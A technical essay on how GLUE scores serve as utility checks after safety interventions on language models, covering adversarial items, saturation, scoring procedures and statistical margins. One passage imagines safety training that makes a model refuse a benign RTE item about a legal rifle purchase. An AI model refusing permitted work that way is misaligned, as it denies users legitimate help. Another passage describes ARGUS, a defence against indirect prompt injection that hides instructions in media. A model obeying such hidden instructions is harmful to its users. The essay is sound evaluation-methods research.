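Among the six standard models in the paper, a high GLUE score didn't predict which would do best on items with altered wording. ELECTRA had the highest ordinary GLUE average but the second-lowest average on the altered items. The averages for altered items include MNLI and the F1 score on QQP.

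These drops are larger than a user would see, because the researchers selected difficult items. The selection especially exaggerates the drops for BERT and RoBERTa, which were in effect used to choose the items. ELECTRA had no part in the selection and still lost 51 points, so the weakness isn't limited to the models used for it. People handle the altered items much better. A single annotator agreed with the majority label between 85% and 92% of the time, depending on the task, although these figures are slightly inflated because the majority includes the annotator's own vote.

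Automatic filters removed 60–80% of the generated items before any annotator saw them, either because the attack failed to fool the other models or because it changed too many words. Annotators then rejected many of the remaining items, so unfiltered attacks are still a poor test. But the explanation in the paper's abstract, that around 90% of the items were lost to changed meanings or confused annotators, isn't quite right, because that figure also includes items that were merely too easy.

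One small group of items tests a likely shortcut in QNLI. In each item, the sentence shares words with the question and looks like an answer, but doesn't answer it. BERT was right on about 11% of these, and ELECTRA and DeBERTa on a little over half. There are only 57 such items across the whole collection, so these percentages are rough.

Researchers have since used the altered items as a safety test. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform that examines models on more than 40 tests of safety and security. One test consists of 576 items from Adversarial GLUE and contributes to a score for "adversarial robustness". The sample items don't try to get a model to break its safety rules, although the paper's overview table calls them jailbreak prompts. One asks whether two questions about dinner and weight loss mean the same thing, and a wrong answer would harm nobody.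 Another test uses 9,592 sentences based on SST-2's validation split, rewritten to read like, for example, Shakespearean English or a tweet.

SST-2 items can count as evidence of utility in one paper and, after some rewording, as evidence of safety in another. If a researcher reports both, the two results aren't independent. An intervention that damages a model's ability to judge sentiment would probably lower both scores, and more practice at judging sentiment would probably raise both. If practice did raise both, that wouldn't show that the model had become safer without losing utility.

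### Saturation

A benchmark is *saturated* when good models score so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates them. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired crowd workers to do all nine GLUE tasks to find out how much room models had left to improve on GLUE. Each worker practised on 20 examples. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test items per task, and the majority vote counted as the human answer.

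| Task | Human estimate | BERT (Large) | Best model, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
| MRPC (accuracy) | 80.8 | 85.4 | 88.2 |
| STS-B (Pearson) | 92.7 | 87.6 | 89.5 |
| QQP (accuracy) | 80.4 | 89.3 | 89.6 |
| MNLI (familiar genres) | 92.0 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
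| GLUE average | 87.1 | 80.5 | 83.9 |

The best model's QNLI score is from the corrected release of that task, and the other two QNLI scores are from the original. When Nangia and Bowman estimated human performance, BERT had already scored above their estimate on QQP, QNLI and MRPC. By early July 2019, another system had reached an average of 88.4, 1.3 points above the human average, and models had outscored people on four of the nine tasks.

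In *SuperGLUE*, Wang and colleagues concluded that GLUE was no longer suitable for measuring progress. They collected about 30 proposals for new tasks and looked for ones that the best systems could not solve but most college-educated English speakers could. They kept only the two hardest GLUE tasks, RTE and a reworked WNLI. Models had improved on RTE from about 56% to 86.3% in little more than a year, but still scored more than seven points below people.

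Passing the human average on GLUE was a weaker achievement than it sounds. Nangia and Bowman called their estimate of human performance conservative because the crowd workers weren't experts and had very little training. On CoLA, an earlier panel of linguistics PhD students had scored about five points higher than those workers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that such human baselines are too unreliable to support claims of superhuman performance. In 2019, models also scored only 42 on GLUE's own diagnostic set, about half the human score, and were near or below chance on some points of grammar and logic.

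It is harder to say exactly how well current models do on GLUE, because their developers have stopped submitting results. GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI with no training examples in the prompt, close to the human estimate of 92%. I expect the leading models of 2026 to be near the ceiling on all four tasks that safety researchers commonly use. But saturation depends on the model. The BERT model in the debiasing study at the start of section one averaged only 79 on GLUE, so its score had plenty of room to rise or fall.

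### Practice on the tasks, and disputed labels

A high score is also weaker evidence of language ability if the model has already trained on the task. This is quite likely if the model has gone through *instruction tuning*, which is fine-tuning on many tasks written as instructions. One of the best-known collections of such tasks is FLAN, which Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). FLAN includes RTE, SST-2, QNLI and QQP. It also includes PAWS, so if a model trained on FLAN scores well on PAWS, the score may partly reflect that training.

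*Contamination* in the strict sense means that the model has seen the test items and their answers, which is different from training on a task's public training split. Contamination is also possible with GLUE, because its validation items and labels have been on the web for years. Many developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't easily rule out either kind of exposure for their models.

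Nangia and Bowman's results give some idea of how much extra training on a task raises the score. They compared BERT fine-tuned on 500 examples of each task with BERT fine-tuned on the full training set. The extra data added 6.8 points on SST-2, 7.0 on QNLI, 8.6 on RTE and 13.9 on QQP. BERT is small by today's standards, and a stronger model would probably gain less.

QQP may benefit most because its labels follow conventions that are hard to guess. Nangia and Bowman couldn't write short instructions for the task that matched the labels. They also looked separately at the items on which all five annotators agreed. The human score on these items shows how often a unanimous panel contradicts the official label:

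- never on SST-2
- 2.6% of the time on RTE
- 4.9% of the time on QNLI
- 10.6% of the time on QQP

Some of these contradictions are probably wrong labels, and others may come from instructions that didn't match how the original labellers worked. The percentages come from at most 500 items per task, so they are only a rough guide to disputed labels. On the QQP items on which the five people were unanimous, BERT agreed with the official labels 92.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the people. This is most likely because BERT had learned Quora's labelling habits from 364,000 examples, which helps it score well on QQP but has little other use.

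### Which faults matter when a model is compared with itself?

In a utility check, the score has to fall when language ability falls, but it doesn't have to be a good measure of that ability in absolute terms. Some of the faults above are harmless by this standard, because they affect the scores before and after the intervention in the same way.

Wrong labels are mostly harmless. Suppose a task has two labels, a share $e$ of the official ones are wrong at random, and a model's true accuracy is $a$. The model gets credit when it is right on a correctly labelled item or wrong on a mislabelled one, so its measured accuracy is

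$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

If a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong, the measured fall in accuracy is the true fall multiplied by $1-2e$. With 10% of the labels wrong, a five-point fall shows up as four points. This makes small changes harder to see but doesn't hide large ones. The calculation doesn't hold if the model has learned the labelling habits, as BERT seems to have done on QQP. An intervention could then disturb those habits and lower the score without affecting the model's understanding of the questions.

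A saturated score can still fall, but a strong model may answer most of the easy items correctly by a wide margin, and so keep getting them right after moderate damage. Training on the task could have a similar effect if the ability to label film reviews survives an intervention that harms less practised skills. Comparing scores from before and after the change does not remove either effect, and both would make the model look less damaged than it is.

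Shortcuts worry me most because experiments have directly shown what they can hide. If an intervention turned the version of BERT trained on both QQP and PAWS into the version trained on QQP alone, its accuracy on reordered questions would fall from 85.0% to 33.5%, but its QQP score wouldn't change. Even a complete loss of word order might lower the QQP score only a little. A simple model in the PAWS experiments that used only single words and adjacent word pairs scored 83.2% on QQP, about seven points below BERT.

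A score can also fall when a model improves. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to find shortcuts and train models not to use them. With this training, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.6% to 83.7%, which a utility check would have recorded as minor damage. But its accuracy on the HANS items where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer rose from 9.5% to 54.3%. That last figure varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 19 points, but the improvement is still large.

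None of these experiments involved a safety intervention. The researchers changed the training data or method to alter the use of shortcuts, so the results show that the standard tasks can miss some failures, but not how often debiasing, editing or unlearning causes them. The risk is probably greatest when a researcher fine-tunes the model on the task after the intervention, because the model can then relearn the shortcut.

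A model can also become more fragile while its GLUE score barely changes. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested BERT with and without SMART, a training method meant to make models more robust. With SMART, the average GLUE score was almost the same (85.7 versus 85.8), but the average on the altered items was somewhat lower (30.3 versus 33.7).

The obvious remedy is to run a test such as HANS or PAWS alongside the ordinary task. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) does this for Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, using MNLI to measure general performance and HANS to measure shortcut use. The extra test adds little work because HANS also has fixed labels.

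A model can also improve its overall HANS score just by predicting "entailment" less often. When Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning along with the sentence, its HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. They concluded that the diagrams had mainly made the model more likely to reject entailment. Reporting scores separately for the entailment and non-entailment halves of HANS makes such a shift visible. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) does this and uses accuracy on the non-entailment half as its key measure of whether a model relies on shortcuts.

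## How is a GLUE score obtained from a language model?

GLUE tasks require labels, but a language model produces probabilities for words. Researchers get labels from the model in four common ways, and papers call the result "GLUE" whichever way they use. The same model can do well under one procedure and fail completely under another.

| Procedure | What the researcher trains | What a high score shows | RTE score if the ability is gone |
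|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a new classification layer | The whole model | The model can learn or relearn the task | About 50% |
| Classifier on frozen representations | A small separate classifier | The model still encodes the information | About 50% |
| Label-probability scoring | Nothing | The model finds the right label more probable than the wrong one | About 50% |
| Generated-answer scoring | Nothing | The model writes the right label | Between 0% and about 50% |

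### Procedures that train on the task

Debiasing papers that use BERT usually fine-tune the whole model. For RTE, the researcher does the following.

1. Join the text and the hypothesis into one input and run it through the model, which produces a list of numbers, $h$, that represents the pair.
2. Add a new layer with random starting weights $W$ and $b$, which turns $h$ into one number per label. A standard function called softmax converts these into probabilities: $p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)_y$.
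3. Train the new layer and all of the model's own weights on the 2,490 training pairs.
4. Take the more probable label for each of the 277 validation pairs and count the correct ones.

The researcher does this once for the original model and once for the altered one, so the scores compare two newly trained models that differ slightly from the models before and after the safety intervention. If the altered model had lost some ability but could relearn it from the training data, its score would look normal. The section on debiasing has evidence that this happens.

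How much a model relearns depends heavily on the task. With the common settings of 32 examples per batch and three passes through the data, a model gets about 230 weight updates on RTE, 6,300 on SST-2 and 34,000 on QQP. A normal score on QQP after so many updates is weak evidence about the model's state before this training.

The second procedure doesn't change the model's weights. The researcher runs each training item through the model, saves the activations from one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from them. The classifier is often called a *linear probe* because it only computes a weighted sum of the activations. Since the weights stay fixed, this training can't undo damage to the model, so a fall in the score means that the information needed to predict the label has become harder to read from that layer.

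A probe can score well even if the model can't use the probed information in its answers. The information can also be very crude. Averaged word vectors were enough to score 80.0 on SST-2, so a probe with that score may rely on little more than which words were in the review.

### Label-probability scoring

The other two procedures use a prompt. In *zero-shot* testing the prompt contains only the instruction and the item, and in *few-shot* testing it also contains a few worked examples. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes templates for eight GLUE tasks. Its RTE template contains an instruction to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, followed by both texts and the words "Answer ONLY one of (entailment / not_entailment)".

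In label-probability scoring, the model doesn't write anything. The researcher appends each permitted label to the prompt, reads off how probable the model finds it, and takes the more probable one as the answer. A label may consist of several *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a model processes, so its log probability is a sum over them. For a prompt $x$ and a set of labels $Y$, the answer is

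$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \log p(y \mid x), \qquad \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the label. This is cheap. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) counts one run of the model per candidate answer, compared with one per token for a written reply.

Each extra token can only lower the summed log probability, which puts longer labels at a disadvantage. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log probability by the number of tokens, as *CxMP* (2026) does to compare sentences of different lengths. But this can overcorrect on short labels. Suppose "entailment" is a single token with probability 0.50, and "not entailment" is two tokens with probabilities 0.40 and 0.99, the second being high because little else could follow "not".

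| Label | Log probability | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| not entailment | −0.93 | −0.46 |

For the same model and item, the plain rule gives "entailment" and the normalised rule gives "not entailment". Using label words of one token each, such as "True" and "False", avoids this disagreement.

A model may also favour one label whatever the item. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) corrects for this by dividing the label's probability by its probability after a short generic prompt $x_0$, often just the end of the original prompt:

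$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \left[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_0)\right]$$

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.1 with no item in the prompt, and 0.6 and 0.2 with a particular QNLI pair in the prompt. The uncorrected answer is "yes", but the corrected answer is "no" because the pair lowers the probability of "yes" and doubles that of "no". In a utility check, this correction can remove a real effect of the intervention from the score. If debiasing makes a model more likely to answer "no" to every item, the uncorrected score will probably fall, but the corrected score may not change.

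Another problem is that models spread probability over several spellings of a label. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) adds up the probabilities of "True", "true", "TRUE" and versions with a leading space, then compares the sum with the equivalent sum for "False".

None of these adjustments helps if the model was not going to write a label. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would get it right, choosing from five numbers. On 118 of 120 items, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, was about to answer the quoted question with a letter instead. The five numbers had a median combined probability of around $10^{-15}$, but the scoring rule returned a forecast every time. In a related test on three Qwen3 models, such forecasts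 were no better than chance at ranking which readers would be right.

Guo and colleagues propose reporting the *option mass*, the total probability the model gives to the first tokens of the permitted answers. A score can still be useful when this value is low. In another of their tests, the permitted answers had almost no probability, but comparing them with each other still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. I would treat low option mass as a reason to read what the model writes.

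### Generated-answer scoring

Here the model writes a reply and a program searches it for the correct label. *Antibody*, the fine-tuning defence in section one, scores SST-2 this way. The score depends on the search rule as well as the model, and ARGUS has two rules with an important difference.

ARGUS is a defence against *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions inside an image, video or recording that a model is asked to process. GLUE is not a utility check in this work. Lu and colleagues used GLUE items as the attacker's hidden instructions when they tuned the defence, and dropped STS-B because its answers are numbers. Their metrics include:

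- *Attacker Instruction Accuracy*, the share of replies that contain the correct answer to the hidden instruction. *User Instruction Accuracy* applies the same rule to the user's own request.
- *Attacker Instruction Following Rate*, which for GLUE items counts a reply that contains any valid label, right or wrong.

Accepting any label makes sense for the following rate, because a model that answers the attacker's question wrongly has still obeyed the attacker. The same rule would be useless for measuring utility, because a model that wrote "positive" after every film review would score 100%.

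The rule that requires the correct answer has its own flaw, at least as the formula is written. It accepts any reply that contains the correct label, and "not_entailment" contains "entailment", so a model that always wrote "not_entailment" would score 100% on RTE. The labels for CoLA, MRPC, QNLI, QQP and WNLI overlap in the same way ("unacceptable" contains "acceptable"), and only those for SST-2 and MNLI do not. This probably did little harm to ARGUS, because Lu and colleagues looked for settings that reduced the attacker's accuracy to zero, and false matches would only make that harder. Their final test used random strings instead of GLUE items. Anyone who copies the rule for a utility check should check for the longer label first or require the whole reply to match.

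Stricter matching makes the opposite error and misses correct replies that are phrased unexpectedly. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared ways of classifying models' written replies to opinion-survey questions. String matching classified 55% of the replies correctly, while a small model trained on hand-labelled replies classified 99% correctly. Replies to a two-label GLUE prompt should be easier to classify than these survey replies. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) uses a language model to check whether a reply agrees with the reference answer, which takes more computation but doesn't require a list of acceptable phrasings.

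### One RTE item under both prompt procedures

Much of the text in RTE comes from news, some of which reports violence. In an invented example, the text is "Police said the gunman bought the rifle legally two days before the attack" and the hypothesis is "The attacker's rifle was a legal purchase". The correct label is *entailment*.

Suppose safety training has made the model refuse any prompt that mentions weapons. The probabilities for the first token of its reply might change as follows, if we treat "entailment" as a single token.

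| First token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "entailment" | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| "not" | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| "I", as in "I'm sorry" | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Anything else | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Label-probability scoring counts the model as correct both before and after the training, because "entailment" is three times as probable as "not" each time, so the score does not change. The option mass, which is the total probability of the two labels, falls from 0.96 to 0.08, but few papers would report that.

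Under generated-answer scoring, the altered model starts its answer with "I" and might write "I'm sorry, but I can't help with questions about violent attacks". The program finds no label in this answer and marks the item wrong. If the refusal were "I can't judge whether this is an entailment", a loose substring search would mark it right.

Both results are accurate, because the model can still recognize that the hypothesis follows but would no longer give an answer to a user who asked. A utility check should measure whether the model does useful work, so the written reply seems to me the better measure for a model that people will talk to.

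Written answers and first-token scoring also give different results on real models. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested Llama2-7b-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, on MMLU. When it wrote its answers, it refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part, but first-token scoring still gave it an answer to each. Across the whole of MMLU, however, its written answers were more accurate (41.0%) than its first-token answers (34.9%), because it often opened with a phrase such as "Sure" and gave its answer later. The two methods disagreed on 51% of its answers but on only 13% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Label-probability scoring can therefore overstate or understate how well a model does when it writes its answers, and larger models seem less affected.

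*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) reports that models which refuse open-ended questions almost never refuse when the question asks for an answer letter. A GLUE prompt that requires one of two labels may suppress refusals in a similar way. If so, even scoring the model's generated answers would understate how often it refuses in ordinary use.

### What a useless model scores

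A model that has to pick one of two labels gets some items right by luck. If a share $s$ of the items has the label "yes" and the model guesses "yes" with probability $q$, its expected accuracy is

$$qs + (1-q)(1-s)$$

On a balanced task, $s$ is 0.5 and the result is 50% for any $q$. On QQP, where the classes are uneven, the result depends on $q$ and can reach 63%. The same reasoning applies to the two procedures that train a classifier, since the classifier always picks a label.

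A written reply may contain no label, in which case it can't be correct even by chance. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) notes that free-text generation doesn't guarantee a valid label on any of its nine datasets. If a share $r$ of the replies contains a label and a share $a$ of those labels is correct, the score is $r \times a$. A model that writes no labels therefore scores 0, and some models fall to this score after editing, as the section on editing and unlearning describes.

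A generated-answer score below 50% is therefore ambiguous. A score of 30% could come from a model that has mostly stopped answering but gets 90% right on the third of the items it does answer, or from one that has lost the ability to do the task and guesses on the 60% of items it answers. Knowing $r$ would distinguish the two cases, but papers rarely report it.

Because the floors differ, drops in score also aren't comparable between papers that use different methods. A model that starts at 80% on RTE and loses the ability entirely will drop 30 points if it must choose a label, and up to 80 points if it writes freely. A 15-point drop under forced choice would take this model halfway to guessing.

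### Prompt wording, label words and examples

Researchers who use the same procedure can still word the question differently. On RTE, ARGUS asks for "entailment" or "not_entailment". *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) follows the hypothesis with "True or False?" and asks for "Yes or No" on QNLI. "True" and "False" are ordinary answers, whereas "not_entailment" is dataset jargon that a model may have learned only from training on GLUE.

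Older work found that the choice of prompt can change a score greatly. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, cites a gap of up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning, and a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this comes from the scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, although none of the benchmarks was from GLUE. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under label-probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and a second model judged them, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the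 judged answers, but 12 scores with so small a standard deviation can't be that far apart, so this is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

The low end, 25%, is the score expected from guessing among four options. The same model answered about 90% of the questions correctly in writing, so under the worst template the label probabilities were almost unrelated to its ability to answer the questions. Human annotators supported the judge's verdict when they checked Gemma-2's written answers to 50 of the questions and found that 86% were consistently right or wrong under all 12 templates.

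Hua and colleagues found written answers steadier than label probabilities, and Wang, Ma and colleagues found them more consistent in five of six models when they shuffled the options. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) disagrees, calling generated answers noisy and dependent on the exact prompt, and adds label probabilities as a check, but its evidence is less direct than that of Hua and colleagues. Written answers are steadier only if the replies are interpreted competently, and a crude search for labels in the text could bring the noise back.

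The prompt may hardly affect the strongest models' scores. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models score 97–99% on questions from the American law-school entrance test with no special prompt, with an expert persona or with a constrained answer format. But safety researchers mostly work with smaller models, and the smaller models' scores in that study varied too much to show that the prompt made no difference.

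Worked examples show the model which label words to use, but they can also bias it towards a particular label. Wang, Ma and colleagues gave Llama2-70b-Chat a dummy example that ended in "Answer: C". First-token scoring then gave C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the model was instructed to start with a single letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly. A few-shot RTE prompt in which most of the examples are labelled *entailment* could have a similar effect.

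Using the same prompt before and after the intervention removes part of this problem, but it doesn't help if the intervention changes how the model responds to that prompt, for instance by making it open every reply with a polite sentence. Testing both versions of the model with several prompts would reveal this.

### Scoring rewritten text instead of the model

Njeh, Nakouri and Jaafar (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models*, instead use GLUE to check whether their safety intervention preserves meaning. The intervention is a separate BART-based model that rewrites a chatbot's toxic replies. They passed both sentences of each MRPC pair through this model, then used an existing DeBERTa-based classifier to predict whether the two still meant the same thing. The classifier's accuracy was 56.8% on the original pairs and 56.1% on the rewritten ones.

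They conclude that the rewriting doesn't significantly alter meaning, but the test can't support that. About two thirds of MRPC pairs are labeled "equivalent", so always giving that answer would beat the classifier. A classifier this poor can hardly detect a change in meaning. Even a good one would compare the rewritten sentences only with each other, not with the originals. If the rewriting turned both sentences of a pair into the same bland remark, they would still count as equivalent. The score also doesn't measure the chatbot, which wasn't used in the test.

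### What a paper has to state

A reader can reproduce a GLUE score only if the paper gives the following details.

- **For every score:** the procedure, the exact model version, the data split and number of items, the metric, and the label that counts as "yes" if the metric is F1.
- **For fine-tuning:** whether all the weights were trained, the learning rate, batch size and number of passes, the random seeds, and how the researcher chose which saved version of the model to test.
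- **For frozen representations:** the layer, the token whose activations the classifier reads, and the type of classifier.
- **For any prompt:** its full text, including any system prompt, the label words, and the worked examples in order.
- **For label probabilities:** the exact strings compared, any length normalisation or bias correction, and the option mass. Even spaces matter here. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which the handling of the space before an answer letter changed accuracy by up to 11%.
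- **For generated answers:** the sampling temperature, the maximum length, the matching rule, the treatment of replies with no label or with both, and the share of replies that contained no label.

Researchers who use a package such as LM Evaluation Harness can describe much of their method by giving the package version and task name, which determine the default prompt, label words and scoring rule. They still need to report any settings they changed.

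## How large must a change in score be before it means anything?

If a model scores 70.0% on RTE before a safety intervention and 67.1% after it, the intervention may have damaged its language ability, or the fall may be due to which 277 sentence pairs happen to be in the validation split. In a single comparison on RTE, a fall of less than four or five points is usually hard to tell apart from chance. On QQP, a fall of half a point is normally large enough to tell apart from chance.

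### The margin on a single score

The standard approach treats the items in a dataset as a random sample from a much larger set of similar items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, applies it to language models. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ items right, the 95% margin on its score is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table applies this to the four validation splits, using a plausible score for each. Its last column covers the macro-average of the four tasks.

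| Task | Items | Score | 95% margin (points) | Share of the average's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 277 | 70% | ±5.4 | 91% |
| SST-2 | 872 | 95% | ±1.4 | 7% |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 90% | ±0.8 | 2% |
| QQP | 40,430 | 88% | ±0.3 | 0.3% |

The formula assumes that the items are independent, which isn't quite true of QNLI. Its items come from SQuAD, where several questions concern the same paragraph, so a model that misreads the paragraph may get several items wrong. Miller names SQuAD among the datasets that need a correction for this. The correction made the margin 1.1 times as wide on one other reading test and 3 times as wide on another, so QNLI's true margin is probably somewhat more than 0.8.

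Much smaller changes look detectable on the old leaderboard than on the validation splits, because RTE's test set has 3,000 items. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated the smallest improvement over the best 2020 model that a test would detect 80% of the time. It was 1.23 points on RTE and 1.02 on SST-2. All else equal, those figures would rise to about 4 and 1.5 points on the smaller validation splits.

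It seems better to report the tasks separately than to use the macro-average that Wang and colleagues used for the leaderboard. The macro-average counts each task equally, so the least precise task contributes the most uncertainty. The variance of a four-task average is the sum of the four variances divided by 16, and RTE accounts for 91% of that sum. The average has a margin of ±1.4 points. Without RTE the margin would be ±0.6, but RTE is worth keeping for the reasons in section two.

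### The same items before and after

The model answered the same 277 RTE items both times, so only the answers that changed between right and wrong affect the difference between the two scores above. Most of the items that were hard before are still hard after, and they cancel out. Treating the scores as results from separate samples ignores this and gives a margin of ±7.7 points on the difference, which is too wide.

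If the model lost $b$ correct answers and gained $c$, the change in accuracy and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that after the change the model gets 20 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 12 right that it used to get wrong. Its accuracy on the 277 questions has fallen by 8/277, or 2.9 points, with a standard error of 2.0 points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 1.1, so the data are compatible with serious damage or a slight improvement.

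McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues describe as the standard one for this situation, uses the same two counts. If the intervention had no net effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would occur about 22% of the time. With 32 changed answers, the split must be at least 23 to 9, a fall of 5.1 points, to reach the usual 5% threshold on the exact version of the test.

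Statistically significant differences on small datasets exaggerate the true effect. If an intervention really lowers the RTE score by one point, most experiments will miss the loss, and the few that find a significant drop will report one of around five points. Card and colleagues warn about this for small test sets in general. A large change in RTE score from a single comparison is therefore likely to shrink when someone repeats the comparison on new items.

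Chance also affects scores when a model generates answers by random sampling, because the same model can then score differently on the same items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of items. Miller recommends collecting several answers per item and averaging them. In a simple example, collecting four answers instead of one halves the variance. Label-probability scoring avoids sampling noise because it involves no sampling.

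### "No significant difference" and "no loss"

In the RTE example, a paper could truthfully report no significant difference, but it could not conclude that the model was unharmed, because the data would also fit a loss of six points. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant result is expected when two methods are equivalent, but also when the experiment is too small. Testing fewer items therefore makes a real difference more likely to go undetected.

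The gender-bias study in section one made this mistake with its SST-2 result. A confidence interval for the change would have shown how large a loss was still consistent with the data.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims about compressed models and found that none had stated in advance how large a loss would be acceptable. Compression stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. It isn't a safety intervention, but its developers also claim that their altered models are as good as the originals, and the audit is the best evidence on how common this omission is.

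Singh also analysed 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models. In the median comparison, 12% of items changed between right and wrong. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but 128 of these still had items that changed. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 items, 17% of the items went from right to wrong after compression and another 17% went from wrong to right. In most of the 1,707 comparisons, there was too little data either to detect a difference or to show that it was smaller than two points.

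Those percentages may not hold for debiasing or editing. But the number of answers lost and gained is easy to report, and readers can use it to calculate the interval.

### Ruling out a loss

To show that an intervention did little harm, a researcher needs a *non-inferiority test*. The test uses a margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, fixed before anyone sees the data. It also reverses the usual burden of proof. In the version in *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), the researcher starts by assuming that the new model is unacceptably worse and must use the data to reject that assumption.

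The researcher calculates a lower bound on the change in score and checks that it is above the margin. For the RTE example, the one-sided 95% bound is a fall of 6.2 points, so the model would pass only if the researcher had declared beforehand that a loss of more than 6.2 points was acceptable.

The number of items needed depends on the margin $m$ and on the share of answers that change, $p_d$. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing when there is no true loss, it is

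$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\, p_d}{m^2}$$

If 10% of answers change, ruling out a one-point loss takes about 6,200 items. Ruling out a two-point loss takes a quarter as many. If the intervention actually lowers the score by half a point, ruling out a one-point loss takes nearly 25,000 items, because the difference to detect is then only half a point.

Singh uses the same formula for equivalence, where the model must be neither worse nor better by more than the margin. The formula seems too lenient for that purpose because two tests have to pass instead of one. When the true difference is zero, the chance of passing both is closer to 60% than 80%. The formula is right for a utility check, which only needs to rule out a loss.

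| Task | Smallest loss it can rule out, 10% of answers changed | 5% of answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 4.7 points | 3.3 points |
| SST-2 | 2.7 points | 1.9 points |
| QNLI | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |
| QQP | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |

RTE and SST-2 are too small to rule out a one-point loss unless the intervention changes almost none of the answers. By this formula, the limit is about 12 of SST-2's 872 answers and only one of RTE's 277. QQP is large enough, as is MNLI, which has 9,815 validation items in familiar genres. But even with more items, QQP wouldn't detect a lost grasp of word order.

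Researchers need a reason for the margin they choose. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses two points because that is the smallest difference its 2,000 items can resolve. That reason is honest, but it has little to do with what a user would notice. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests compressed programming models with a margin of three points, and notes that moving from a 3-billion- to a 7-billion-parameter model gains at least 5.2 points. A safety researcher could justify a margin in a similar way, by comparing it with the gap in score between two sizes of the same model.

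A margin chosen after seeing the results proves much less than one chosen beforehand, because some margin will always be wide enough to cover the change. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on a model's activations, reports a check with a seven-point margin suggested by a reviewer. It handles this well by stating that the margin was chosen after the results and that nobody had shown a difference of that size to be negligible.

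A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on Korean and English versions of the same puzzles. Four models showed a significant gap between the languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the paper's ten-point margin. QQP has 40,430 items, so it will often show significant changes of less than half a point, and researchers shouldn't present these as damage without explaining why they matter.

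### Variation between training runs

If the researcher fine-tunes the model on each task before scoring it, the score also depends on a random seed, which sets the starting weights of the new classification layer and the order of the training data. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) varied these two separately and found that they contribute about equally to the spread in scores.

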